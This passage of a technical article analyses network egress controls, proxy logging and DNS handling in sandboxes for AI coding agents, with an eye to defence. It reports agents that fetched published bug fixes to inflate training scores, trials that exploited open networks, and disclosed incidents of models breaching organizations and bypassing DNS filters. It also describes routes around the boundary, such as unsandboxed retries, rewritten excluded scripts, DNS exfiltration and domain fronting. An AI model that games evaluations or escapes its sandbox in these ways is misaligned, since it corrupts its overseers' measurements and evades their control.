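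2. The sandbox's network component receives the packet. It sees the original destination directly, so it doesn't need `SO_ORIGINAL_DST`.
3. The component checks the policy, which can take into account the destination, the protocol, related DNS lookups and, where necessary, the server's TLS identity.
4. If the policy forbids the connection, the component drops or rejects it, and the program sees an ordinary network failure.
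5. If the policy allows it, the component opens a CONNECT tunnel to an egress service that many sandboxes share. It attaches the sandbox's identity and the relevant policy to the tunnel.
6. The egress service makes or routes the request and logs it under that sandbox.

Beam's design is transparent to the program in the sandbox but explicit to the egress service. V7's token also identifies each run, but the client has to send it. Beam's design requires nothing from the client, so a program can't cause the identity to be missing by ignoring a setting.

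An iptables setup starts with a machine that forwards packets, so it needs a rule to block the ones it doesn't redirect. Reflection's component creates a new connection for each allowed flow, so it drops unrecognized packets by default. The sandbox must have no other network interface, or packets could bypass the component. The policy doesn't depend on the sandbox technology, which mattered because Reflection moved some tasks from gVisor to small virtual machines for better compatibility with Linux.

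The egress service can also send package requests to an internal mirror or a saved snapshot of a package registry. A client that asks for the public registry then gets its files from Reflection's copy. If the log names only the requested host, an investigator who does not know about the substitution could wrongly conclude that the request reached the public registry.

The egress service logs requests only after the policy check. A connection that the component refuses never reaches that service, so attempt C may not appear in the log. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't mention a log of refusals or explain how the design carries allowed UDP traffic, which can't go through an ordinary CONNECT tunnel. It also contains no test of the network controls. The design fits the four premises well on paper, but Reflection has published no evidence that it closed every route.

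### What changes for the client

The main benefit of interception is that programs can reach permitted web servers without proxy support. This includes Java, Gradle, Node.js with its proxy switch off, and installation scripts that open their own connections. The proxy records all of these connections. An operator doesn't need to find out which proxy variables each program reads, or to let incompatible commands run outside the sandbox.

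Failures are harder to interpret. An explicit proxy can tell its client that it has refused a request. With interception, the client believes it is talking to the server, and several things can mislead it:

- The proxy usually accepts the TCP connection before it contacts the server. The client can therefore report a successful connection to a host that is down or forbidden.
- If the proxy answers a forbidden HTTPS connection with an unencrypted error page, the client was expecting TLS and reports a protocol error. The user never sees the page.
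- If the proxy closes the connection or stops responding, the failure looks like an unreliable network.

Users of GitHub's firewall can get different errors for the same policy. GitHub shows a forbidden request ending in a 403 error after CONNECT, but its introductory example ends in a timeout. A program that ignores the proxy variables may get a TLS error even for a host on the allowlist, and a developer who sees that error is more likely to suspect a certificate than a missing proxy setting.

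Some protocols also break when a proxy sits between client and server. An operator could redirect all TCP ports to a proxy that can relay any stream of bytes, which would let attempt E through and record it by address and port. But a proxy often waits for the client's first bytes to identify the protocol. In MySQL's protocol, the server sends the first message, so the client and the proxy would wait for each other until one timed out. The operator can avoid this by configuring the proxy to relay traffic on specified ports without inspecting it.

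Packet size can also cause problems, because packets in Freestyle's tunnel have to be slightly smaller than usual. Routers often correct for this on traffic they forward, but a redirected connection ends at the exit node, so the usual correction misses half of it. Freestyle therefore adds a rule that sets a smaller packet size before the redirection takes effect.

Interception doesn't make HTTPS readable. To log URLs, a transparent proxy has to decrypt the traffic just as an explicit one does, and every client has to trust its certificate authority. Freestyle installs the certificate in the system's store and then lists the clients that need more:

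| Client | Extra step |
|---|---|
| Python Requests | Set `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| HTTPX | Set `SSL_CERT_FILE` |
| Node.js | Set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Java | Import the certificate with `keytool` |
| Programs in a Docker container | Install or mount the certificate there too, and set the client's own options |

The operator is now setting environment variables for particular clients again, which transparent interception was supposed to make unnecessary. But someone will notice if one is missing, because a client that doesn't trust the certificate can't continue, whereas a client that ignores `HTTPS_PROXY` on an open network connects without leaving a record.

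Programs that use certificate pinning accept only a particular certificate or authority, so they will fail under interception no matter which certificates the operator installs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* and Freestyle both report this limit. Freestyle's remedy is to exclude from interception the hosts that these programs connect to. If the excluded traffic goes straight to the server, it will not appear in the log, so it is better for the proxy to relay it without decrypting it.

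GitHub leaves decryption off by default, partly because of certificate pinning and partly to keep the encryption intact between the agent and the server. If an operator turns it on, each session gets a new certificate authority. The authority's certificate is valid for at most a day, only the agent's container trusts it, and the firewall deletes the private key when the session ends. These limits matter because anyone who obtained the key could impersonate websites to programs that trust the authority.

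### The eight attempts under redirection

Suppose the firewall redirects IPv4 and IPv6 traffic on TCP ports 80 and 443 to a proxy that supports interception. Clients that don't know about the proxy look up hostnames themselves, so the operator also runs a DNS resolver as part of the boundary. The proxy can match each connection to a name on its allowlist. The table compares two versions of this setup, one that forwards all other traffic and one that logs and drops it.

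| Attempt | Other traffic open | Default drop | Proxy log in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `curl`, permitted host | Leaves | Leaves | Allowed |
| B: `npm`, permitted host | Leaves | Leaves | Allowed |
| C: `curl`, forbidden host | Proxy refuses it | Proxy refuses it | Refused |
| D: script with its own TLS connection | Leaves | Leaves | Allowed |
| E: database driver | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |
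| F: HTTP/3 client | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |
| G: program with its own DNS query | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |

R(p) is {A, B, C, D} in both versions. With other traffic open, E(p) is {A, B, D, E, F, G}. Six flows leave, and the proxy records three of them, one more than it records with proxy variables on an open network. With the default drop, E(p) shrinks to {A, B, D}, and the proxy records all three.

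The proxy sees four of the seven attempts either way, so once again its log doesn't reveal whether the other routes were closed.

Compared with the enforced explicit proxy, the default drop version lets out one more flow, D, and records it. Both logs are complete. If D's destination had been forbidden, its proxy would have logged the refusal with its other decisions, whereas the explicit design would have recorded only an address and a port in the drop log.

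E, F and G appear in the drop log here because the firewall logs every packet before dropping it. Together, the two logs cover all seven attempts. With V7's rules they cover five, because those rules drop UDP without logging it.

F may continue after the packet is dropped. Many HTTP/3 clients retry over TCP, and the firewall would redirect that attempt to the proxy. Rejecting the UDP packet, as Freestyle does, makes the fallback faster because the client gets an immediate error instead of waiting for a timeout.

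H, which starts outside the sandbox, still reaches its destination in both versions.

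## Who resolves the hostname and which destination the log records

Unlike explicit proxying, transparent interception requires a working DNS resolver for the programs in the sandbox. Suppose `npm` is fetching a file from `registry.npmjs.org`. If it uses the proxy variables, it puts that hostname in its CONNECT request and the proxy looks up the address. If it ignores them, it has to look up the address itself, because it needs an IP address to open a connection. If that lookup fails, `npm` can't open a connection, so the firewall has none to redirect.

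With transparent interception, the operator also has to control and record DNS lookups. The proxy receives the destination as an IP address, which may not match the hostname in the request, so the log could show the wrong destination.

### Removing DNS from the sandbox

A DNS query can carry data out of a sandbox in the hostname being looked up. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries the servers responsible for that domain, and whoever runs those servers sees the name. Limiting the sandbox to one trusted resolver doesn't prevent this if that resolver forwards the query.

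V7's isolated Docker network had this gap because, as simedw found, Docker still attached its own resolver to the container at 127.0.0.11. The final version removes the container's resolver settings, and the firewall drops any DNS queries that programs send anyway. Clients still have to find the proxy, so V7 writes its name and address into `/etc/hosts`, a local file that programs check before using DNS. The proxy looks up all other hostnames.

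simedw also had a policy reason for this. If the agent looks up hostnames itself, a name can be on the allowlist while the address behind it is one that the operator would never permit. When the proxy does the lookup, the same component checks the name, checks the address and opens the connection.

The empty network namespaces in Claude Code and Codex have the same effect on Linux, because a DNS query has no route out. On macOS, programs normally pass DNS lookups to a system service outside the sandbox, so a Seatbelt profile has to deny access to that service too. The "Could not resolve host" errors that Anthropic lists for macOS suggest that Claude Code's profile does this.

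Some clients use the proxy but look up the destination's hostname first, so they fail in a sandbox without DNS. simedw mentions that Claude Code needs a setting to indicate that the proxy resolves hostnames. SOCKS clients have a similar option. In curl, a proxy address starting with `socks5://` makes the client do the lookup, while `socks5h://` leaves it to the proxy.

### A resolver inside the boundary

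In a transparent design, the operator usually runs a resolver as part of the boundary and blocks the route to all others. The simplest kind forwards each query to the Internet and returns the real answer. The forwarded query is itself a flow out of the sandbox, so the resolver has to record it and check the name against the allowlist before forwarding it. If only the proxy checks the name, any data in the name has already left the sandbox by the time the proxy refuses the connection.

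A program can also send DNS queries to a resolver over HTTPS. These look like ordinary web traffic, so they go to the proxy, which allows them only if the resolver's hostname is on the allowlist.

httpjail now avoids forwarding altogether. In September 2025, Coder described a default configuration that permitted all DNS traffic. A later version of the documentation describes a different arrangement for strong mode on Linux, in which httpjail intercepts every query and returns the same dummy address, 6.6.6.6. According to Coder, no query reaches a public resolver. The program then tries to connect to 6.6.6.6, and the redirection rules send that connection to the proxy. Any address would do, since its only purpose is to make the program send a packet. But the packet's original destination is now the same for every host, so the proxy has to take the real one from the web request.

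OpenSandbox, a sandbox platform, is designed to intercept each DNS lookup, check the name, and add the resulting addresses to a firewall's list of permitted addresses until the answer expires. One version of its documentation lists the DNS part as working and the firewall part as planned. Without the firewall, a program can connect to any address it already knows. The firewall would still let the program reach any site at a permitted address, and unrelated sites often share an address. A log of the lookups would show the names that programs looked up, which may differ from the sites they contacted.

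The sample development container for Codex also relies on a firewall with an allowlist. OpenAI calls it a starting point and advises operators who depend on it to refresh the addresses as DNS answers expire, or to use a DNS-aware firewall.

### Steering traffic with DNS answers

A resolver can also bring traffic to the proxy by returning the proxy's own address. This is the simplest of three routing methods in ironsh's *iron-proxy* (2026), an open-source proxy for build jobs and coding agents. In its example, the proxy and its resolver share the address 172.20.0.2:

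1. The operator sets 172.20.0.2 as the container's resolver.
2. `curl` looks up `httpbin.org` and receives the answer 172.20.0.2.
3. `curl` connects to that address on port 443 and starts TLS as if it had reached `httpbin.org`.
4. The proxy reads the hostname from the TLS handshake, makes a certificate for it, decrypts the request and checks the allowlist.
5. If the request is allowed, the proxy looks up the real address and connects to it.

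The lookup in step 5 has to use a different resolver. Otherwise, according to iron-proxy's release notes, the proxy would loop through its own DNS.

This is transparent to `curl`, even though the firewall doesn't redirect any traffic. It also works for Java, Node.js and other clients that ignore proxy variables, as long as they look up names in the usual way. The resolver can give its standard answer without querying another server, so most lookups stay inside the boundary.

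But steering affects only programs that ask that resolver. ironsh acknowledges that a program can easily bypass it with a fixed IP address or its own resolver, so steering alone is advisory. The operator can list `passthrough` names, for which the resolver returns the real address. Traffic to those hosts skips the proxy and its log. The list works like `NO_PROXY`, except that every client interprets it the same way.

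The sample configuration enforces steering by adding firewall rules that accept web connections and DNS queries to the proxy's address. The rules log and drop everything else. The table shows both versions.

| Attempt | Steering alone | Steering with the firewall | Proxy log in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `curl`, permitted host | Leaves | Leaves | Allowed |
| B: `npm`, permitted host | Leaves | Leaves | Allowed |
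| C: `curl`, forbidden host | Proxy refuses it | Proxy refuses it | Refused |
| D: script with its own TLS connection | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |
| E: database driver | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |
| F: HTTP/3 client | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |
| G: program with its own DNS query | Leaves | Firewall drops it | No line |

With steering alone, six flows leave and the proxy log records two of them, the same result as with proxy variables on an open network. D bypasses the proxy because it already has the server's address. If the script had looked up the name first, steering would have sent its traffic to the proxy. With the firewall, the proxy log records every flow that leaves, and the drop log records the other four attempts.

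The sample firewall rules apply only to IPv4, so the operator has to disable IPv6 or write matching rules for it. The container loads the rules itself, so it needs permission to change the firewall. ironsh recommends dropping that permission before the real workload starts, as premise 4 requires.

The third routing method uses TPROXY. The sample rules divert TCP ports 80 and 443 and accept all other traffic, so a DNS query to another resolver would still leave, as in attempt G. The firewall version would stop it. ironsh describes TPROXY as the strongest guarantee against bypassing the proxy and says it catches fixed addresses, other resolvers and anything else a program might try, but that claim is too strong for these rules.

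PowerDNS, which makes DNS software, uses steering more selectively. Its filter returns the proxy's address only when it flags a host as one the client shouldn't connect to directly, so the proxy log covers only the flagged hosts.

iron-proxy can also work as an explicit proxy. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes using it that way, through proxy variables, for the Docker sandboxes of the company's Hermes agent. It warns that a Node.js program could open its own connection and bypass the proxy, so in that set-up the proxy is only advisory.

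### Destinations that a client declares

A proxy can learn a connection's destination from two addresses that the network or the proxy observes, or from names that the client supplies.

| Information in the log | Source | Declared or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname in a CONNECT request | An explicit client | Declared |
| Original destination address | The first packet of an intercepted connection | Observed by the network |
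| Server name in the TLS handshake | The client, usually unencrypted | Declared |
| HTTP `Host` header | The client, inside the encryption if it uses HTTPS | Declared |
| Address the proxy connected to | The proxy's own outgoing connection | Observed by the proxy |

The server name in the TLS handshake, known as Server Name Indication (SNI), tells a machine that hosts several sites which certificate to present.

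An observed address is reliable, but it often isn't enough to identify the site, because a content delivery network (CDN) can serve thousands of sites from the same addresses. A name is more useful to an investigator, but the client can supply any name it likes.

A hostname declared by the client is still good evidence of the destination if the proxy uses it to decide where to connect. Suppose a client with explicit proxy settings asks for `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy looks up that name and connects to the resulting address. As long as DNS returns the right address, the client can't make the proxy log that name and connect somewhere else.

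An intercepting proxy, by contrast, receives both a name and an address, and the two may not match. Suppose a program opens a connection to 198.51.100.7 and its TLS handshake contains `registry.npmjs.org`, but the address doesn't belong to that registry. If the proxy approves and logs the name but connects to the address, the log still has an entry for the connection, but the entry names a registry that the program never contacted.

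GOST's *Transparent Proxy* describes a `sniffing` setting, off by default, that makes the proxy use the `Host` header or SNI as its target instead of the client's original address. Squid, the proxy in GitHub's firewall, also connects to the original address by default, according to Squid's *client_dst_passthru*.

An explicit proxy can receive two hostnames for one connection, one in the CONNECT request and one in the TLS handshake (the SNI). agentgateway's *Egress proxy* documents a mode for each. In route mode, the proxy matches the CONNECT hostname against its allowlist. In tunnel mode, it opens the tunnel, matches the SNI instead, and connects to the host the SNI names. PowerDNS's proxy similarly ignores the destination in a SOCKS request and uses the later `Host` header or SNI. If one of these proxies logged the name it ignored, the log could show the wrong destination even though the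 proxy had enforced its policy correctly.

An HTTPS request also names a site in its `Host` header, which is encrypted. Some large hosting services use this header to choose the site, so a client can give one name in the TLS handshake and request a different site over the same connection, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's proxy decides based on the hostname the client supplies, without inspecting TLS, so code in the sandbox could reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. If it did, the log would contain the permitted hostname.

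A proxy that logs both the hostname and the address makes some mismatches between them visible without decryption. The sample log line from ironsh, for a request to `httpbin.org`, gives the hostname, the path, the proxy's decision and the reply's status, but no address, so an investigator can't use it to check whether the name led to the right server. Looking up the name again may not help, because its DNS answer may have changed since the run. A better log would include the name the proxy used, the address it connected to and, for an intercepted connection, the original destination.

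### Checking the address behind a permitted name

Even when the proxy does the lookup, a permitted name can resolve to an address inside the operator's network, because whoever controls the domain's DNS chooses the address. The usual example is the cloud address that provides temporary credentials.

Proxies for agents therefore check the address after the name has passed the allowlist, but their rules differ.

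| Proxy | Refuses a permitted name if | Private networks, such as 10.0.0.0/8 |
|---|---|---|
| V7 | Any of its addresses is not publicly routable | Refused |
| Claude Code | All of its addresses are local | Allowed |
| Codex | It resolves to a non-public address, or the lookup fails | Refused by default |
| iron-proxy | Its address is on a deny list, which by default covers loopback and cloud metadata addresses | Allowed by default |

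Claude Code counts loopback addresses, link-local addresses (including the cloud metadata address) and the machine's own addresses as local. Anthropic added the check for these addresses in version 2.1.284. Before that, the proxy connected to whatever address a permitted hostname resolved to. The check doesn't apply when Claude Code sends traffic through a company's upstream proxy, because the upstream proxy resolves the hostname.

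Nous Research extends iron-proxy's deny list to private networks and to IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form, which could otherwise bypass a rule for the IPv4 version. Docker's sandbox proxy also checks addresses against blocked ranges, but its documentation suggests it does so only for hostnames the operator hasn't explicitly allowed.

Checking a hostname's address before connecting may not be enough, because in DNS rebinding the address changes between lookups. If the proxy looks up the name once to check it and again to connect, it may approve a public address and then connect to a private one. The log shows the approved name whichever address the proxy connects to.

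V7's proxy prevents this by pinning the address, so it connects to the same address it checked. simedw notes that this depends on the proxy doing all the DNS lookups. Codex makes what OpenAI calls a best-effort check, which reduces the risk of rebinding but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI writes that full prevention would require pinning the address through to the connection, and advises operators who expect hostile DNS to control egress at a lower layer too. For example, a firewall outside the proxy could block its connections to private networks, even if the proxy had approved the hostname.

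### Squid's comparison of name and destination

Under interception, the client has already chosen an address, so the proxy can check whether that address belongs to the name in the request. Squid always looks up the name in an intercepted request's `Host` header and compares the results with the packet's original destination. It doesn't do this for ordinary explicit requests by default.

Squid checks the hostname in the request's Host header against the destination address because trusting the header alone let malicious scripts get around browser restrictions. If the two don't match, Squid by default logs a security warning, doesn't cache the response, and sends the request to the address the client chose. Because the request still goes through, an investigator has to read the warnings along with the request log. If `host_verify_strict` is on, Squid rejects the request with an error.

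For intercepted HTTPS, Squid can compare the SNI with the destination in the same way. According to Squid's *Host header forgery detected*, Squid stops the TLS connection if they don't match, although its developers have proposed changing how it handles mismatches.

The comparison also produces false alarms. A CDN may give different addresses to different resolvers, or change its addresses every few minutes, so Squid's lookup may not return the address the client received. Squid's documentation recommends giving the proxy and its clients the same resolver, which is easy if the operator already runs one for the sandbox. It also recommends against using Google's 8.8.8.8 directly, because that resolver's answers change especially quickly. GitHub's firewall lets agents query Google's resolvers, so using Squid for interception there would probably cause false alarms. GitHub would also have to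 move the firewall's redirection rules to where Squid can recover the original destination.

DNS steering and httpjail's dummy answers don't work with this check, because the address the client receives never belongs to the name it asked for. Squid's main recommended fix is to configure clients to use the proxy explicitly, so that Squid does the lookup and there is no separate address to compare.

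Domain fronting can pass a comparison of the handshake's hostname with the destination address when the two sites share addresses. The hostname in the handshake resolves to the address the client contacted, and the name of the site the client actually requests is encrypted.

### What TLS termination adds

A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the `Host` header and compare it with the name it approved. It also opens its own TLS connection to the server, so it can check that the server has a valid certificate for that name. A valid certificate is stronger evidence of the server's identity than a DNS answer, because a server at the wrong address normally can't produce one. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't make this check with TLS 1.3, the current version, because it encrypts the server's certificate.

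Decryption helps only if the proxy makes these comparisons. Claude Code has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that lets its proxy insert real credentials into requests, but Anthropic says the setting adds no content filtering. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that inspects the decrypted traffic. Claude Code's check for local addresses doesn't apply to a custom proxy, so the operator has to provide that check too.

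agentgateway's example for inspecting all HTTPS traffic has the same kind of limit. It decrypts every request, but it has no allowlist and permits every HTTPS destination unless the operator adds one.

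## Traffic from processes and phases outside the boundary

An enforced boundary does not affect programs that run outside it or commands that ran before its rules were in place. Explicit and transparent designs depend equally on premise 1, that the boundary encloses every process whose traffic matters.

To learn where an agent could have sent data, an operator should count traffic from every process that the agent can direct or that runs code the agent has written. With many coding agents, some of those processes run outside the sandbox.

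The most common example is an MCP server, a tool server that communicates with the agent through the Model Context Protocol. It might search a company's support tickets or control a web browser. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run elsewhere and receive requests over the network. Attempt H comes from a local server.

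### What Claude Code runs outside its sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that the model runs and the processes those commands start. Claude Code itself runs outside it, so its own calls to the model don't go through the sandbox's proxy. In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic lists several other sources of traffic that the sandbox doesn't cover:

| What runs outside | Example | What limits it |
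|---|---|---|
| Built-in web tools | `WebFetch`, which retrieves a page | Permission rules |
| Command hooks | A script that Claude Code runs when a session starts | Nothing; it has the user's full access |
| Local MCP servers | A server that searches support tickets | Nothing; it has the user's full access |
| Helper processes | A language server, which analyzes code for the agent | Nothing; it has the user's full access |
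| Excluded commands | `docker compose`, which doesn't work in the sandbox | Permission rules before it starts, then nothing |
| Unsandboxed retries | A command that failed inside the sandbox | Approval before it starts, then nothing |

Suppose the agent needs a page from a documentation site. If it runs `curl`, the request goes through the proxy and appears in the proxy log. If it uses `WebFetch` instead, the request bypasses the proxy, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't apply, and the log has no record of the request.

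Retries can make the proxy log misleading. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code returns the blocked host's name to the model, which may run the command again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user normally has to approve this. But a rule that allows all `curl` commands also allows their retries, so the user sees no prompt. The log then shows that the proxy refused the host, but not that the retry reached it.

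An operator can turn off retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Excluded commands still run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that an exclusion can cover more than the user intended. If an exclusion names a script in the working directory, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

The agent's code can also cross the boundary in files. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from editing the files that define its hooks and MCP servers, along with shell startup files and Git hooks in the working directory. It can't protect the whole project this way, because the agent needs to edit it. If a developer later runs the project's tests in an ordinary terminal, any code the agent added to them runs there with direct network access.

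### The Copilot cloud agent's firewall

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on coding tasks in a hosted environment with a firewall. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment. GitHub configures some MCP servers by default, so the gap can affect a team that has never added one. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

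When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request where people review the agent's changes. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, and reviewers are more likely to notice it there than in a separate log. But a pull request without a warning shows only that the firewall blocked nothing. An MCP server could, without triggering a warning, have contacted an address the firewall would have blocked.

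### Setup phases and cached environments

An agent can work offline only if someone has already installed what it needs. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex cloud, the hosted version of Codex, prepares for a task:

1. It creates a container and checks out the repository.
2. It runs the operator's setup script, which has internet access.
3. It applies the internet setting for the agent, which is off by default.
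4. It runs the agent's commands.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* specifies that setup scripts have full internet access, even where the agent has none. Codex makes stored secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Removing them keeps them from an agent that has followed malicious instructions, but the container still holds them while its network is open. Package installers often run code from the packages they install, so the operator is trusting the packages' developers with the secrets.

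The agent can also influence a later setup phase. If it adds a dependency and someone merges the change, the next setup script may install that package with full internet access.

All outbound traffic from Codex cloud passes through one web proxy, so a single log could cover both phases, but caching makes that log harder to interpret. OpenAI keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. An agent might use a package that a colleague's task downloaded that morning, and an investigator who reads only the log lines from the agent's own task would miss the download.

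Claude Code's cloud sessions can reuse a setup for about seven days, because Anthropic saves a snapshot of the files after setup and starts later sessions from it. To trace a package's origin, an investigator would need to know which snapshot the session used and have the log from when that snapshot was made.

### Avalon-M1's change of policy

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tighten a sandbox's network policy between setup and the agent's first command. The developers trained groups of up to nine cooperating agents, partly on repairing bugs in public software. Some agents looked up the published repair instead of working it out. After the developers removed later changes from the local copy's history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for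 the rest.

The developers couldn't always turn the network off, because setup had to copy repositories and install dependencies. They gave each sandbox its own policy in the egress proxy and let the training environment change it during the run:

1. Setup runs under a policy that allows what it needs.
2. The environment asks the proxy to switch to the agent's policy.
3. The proxy applies the new policy and closes every connection that a program opened under the old one.
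4. The proxy confirms the switch, and the environment starts the agent's first command.

Once the old connections are closed, a program still running from setup can't keep using a tunnel that the new policy would forbid. V7's firewall rules would need a similar step if an operator tightened them during a run, because the first rule accepts packets from connections that are already open.

Waiting for confirmation prevents the agent from starting under the old policy. By contrast, Anthropic says that a change to the network setting of a running Claude Code cloud session takes effect within about a minute. Commands that run during that minute may still have the old access.

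Avalon-M1's agents have administrator rights inside their sandboxes, although with reduced privileges, so Zarov and colleagues keep the network rules outside the sandboxes, in the proxy and the system that manages the containers. If the proxy logs requests under both policies, the log also covers setup and has no gap at the switch between them.

### Permitted intermediaries

Even if every process runs inside the boundary from the start, a permitted host can contact other machines on the agent's behalf, and the proxy log shows only the agent's connection to the permitted host.

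Zarov and colleagues found such a route in tasks that used the Go programming language. Go programs download packages through a public service that can supply any later version of a project, including the one with the fix. An agent that couldn't reach the project on GitHub could get the same code from this service. The service also offered copies of the project under other owners' names.

The developers added rules that deny access to the project and its copies, and placed them before the general rule that allows Go packages. The proxy can apply these rules because it decrypts each request and reads the path. If it could read only hostnames, downloading the forbidden repair would look like any other package download.

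Search services are another kind of intermediary. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live results or gives the agent full access. Search can stay on while shell commands have no network access, so the model can read text from a website even though the command proxy's log is empty and nothing on the user's machine has contacted the site.

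Intermediaries can also pass data outwards. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for data theft. The default allowlist for its cloud sessions also includes every subdomain of `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, which host services for many customers. A log line with one of these hostnames may not show whose account received the data.

As an extra safeguard, OpenAI's Codex cloud can restrict the agent to HTTP methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a read request can still carry data in its URL.

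A permitted host's onward connections don't make the log incomplete as defined, because they never cross the boundary. If the definition counted them, the log would be incomplete under almost any allowlist, because the operator can't observe the connections that other people's servers make.

A machine that does not appear in a complete log may therefore still have received the sandbox's data through a permitted host. An operator can trace the data beyond that host only with the host's own records. The operator can get these from a package mirror it runs, but usually not from a public service.

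### Attempt H

In attempt H, which involves no sandboxed command, the model calls a tool, and the agent software passes the call to the local MCP server. The server then opens an HTTPS connection to a host on the Internet.

| Design | Why it doesn't affect H |
|---|---|
| Proxy variables on an open network | The operator set them inside the sandbox, and the server runs outside it |
| Enforced explicit proxy | The server isn't in the restricted namespace, or its packets don't match the firewall rules |
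| Redirection with a default drop | The rules match only packets from the sandbox |
| DNS steering with a firewall | The server uses the machine's ordinary resolver and network route |

H leaves in every design, and neither the sandbox's proxy log nor its drop log records it. H isn't in E(p), so the logs that were complete for A to G are still complete, but they don't show what the MCP server did.

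A company's network firewall might record H separately, but it would probably attribute the connection to the developer's computer, without showing that an agent had requested it.

### Widening the boundary

One remedy is to put the whole agent inside the boundary, along with its hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic describes several ways to do this for Claude Code, including a container, a virtual machine, and its sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of isolation as the command sandbox to the entire process.

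H then becomes an ordinary attempt from inside the sandbox, and its result depends on the design:

| Design with the MCP server inside | Does H leave, if the policy allows the host? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced explicit proxy, and the server reads the proxy variables | Yes | Proxy log |
| Enforced explicit proxy, and the server ignores them | No | Drop log, if the firewall keeps one |
| Redirection with a default drop | Yes | Proxy log |

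Widening the boundary exposes more programs to the same compatibility problems. For example, an MCP server that connects to a database may stop working if its database driver can't use the proxy.

When the whole Claude Code process runs inside the sandbox, the allowlist also has to include `api.anthropic.com` or another model provider, plus two more hosts for users who sign in with an account. A single policy for everything in the sandbox gives shell commands access to those hosts too. An operator can keep stricter limits on commands by running the command sandbox inside a container.

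Claude Code also has to write to its own configuration directories. Anthropic warns that a session with this access could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The operator has to block writes to particular files within those directories. The runtime protects some project files automatically, but on Linux it builds the list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't cover repositories that the agent creates later.

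The runtime is still a beta research preview. Containers and virtual machines are more established, but somebody has to maintain them and decide which files and login keys to put inside. If an MCP server runs in the same environment as the agent, the agent may be able to access any key the server needs.

### Separate logged exits

GitHub's Agentic Workflows use this approach, logging model calls and tool calls separately from the firewall's traffic. According to GitHub, the separation also keeps keys away from the agent. A trusted gateway in its own container starts the MCP servers and holds their keys, and a separate proxy holds the key for the model provider.

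The agent can use a tool without seeing the tool's key, and the gateway logs what the agent asked for. The log may not show what the MCP server did next. For example, the entry for a search call may not list the machines the server contacted. To get a complete network record for H, the operator would also have to restrict the server's own network access and send its connections through a logging proxy.

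The operator also has to trust more software. GitHub's diagram connects the gateway to Docker's control socket, which the gateway presumably uses to start the server containers. A flaw in the gateway could therefore expose the whole host and undermine the other restrictions.

Claude Code's cloud sessions each run in their own virtual machine, but an operator still has to account for every route out. GitHub operations go through a dedicated proxy, and traffic for MCP connectors, which link a session to outside services, goes through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that neither route depends on the session's list of allowed domains. If a host is missing from the log of requests checked against that list, the session may still have contacted it through a connector.

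## Testing the boundary and making the log fail closed

A design that satisfies premises 2 to 4 can still fail in a particular run. A firewall rule may not load, the machine may lack a package that the sandbox needs, or the proxy may keep forwarding traffic after its disk fills up. The agent is unlikely to report the fault, because an open network tends to make its work easier.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect while training models to repair software. With the network open and each repository's full history in place, a model passed 65% of 60 trials, compared with 50% in sealed sandboxes, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator who saw only the scores. Of the 39 successful trials, 19 had exploited these openings, and seven had fetched source code over the network. No trial in the sealed sandboxes did either.

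Boundaries have failed even at large AI developers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had bypassed DNS filtering during a training run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

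### Probes before the agent starts

An operator can test the boundary by trying connections from inside it before the agent begins. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied*, a study of how security restrictions affect coding agents. Their strictest policy uses an explicit proxy and enforces it with a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy. The proxy allows 205 domains, which they adapted from the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions, plus the address of the agent's model provider.

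Each new sandbox runs three classes of probe:

| Class | What it confirms | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Each restriction blocks what it is meant to block | A request to a host that isn't on the allowlist fails |
| Adversarial | The restriction also holds when a program tries to avoid it | A connection that skips the proxy fails, including from a child process |
| Enablement | Permitted operations still work | A request to a host on the allowlist succeeds |

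If a required probe fails, Davidovich and colleagues discard the attempt and start again in a fresh sandbox, so a broken boundary never counts as a failure by the agent. They also refuse to run the agent if they can't apply a restriction. The probes delete their own files before the agent starts.

Without the enablement probes, which are easy to leave out, a sandbox whose proxy had crashed would pass every network test even though the agent couldn't make the connections it needed. The tests would check only that forbidden connections fail, and with the proxy down they all would.

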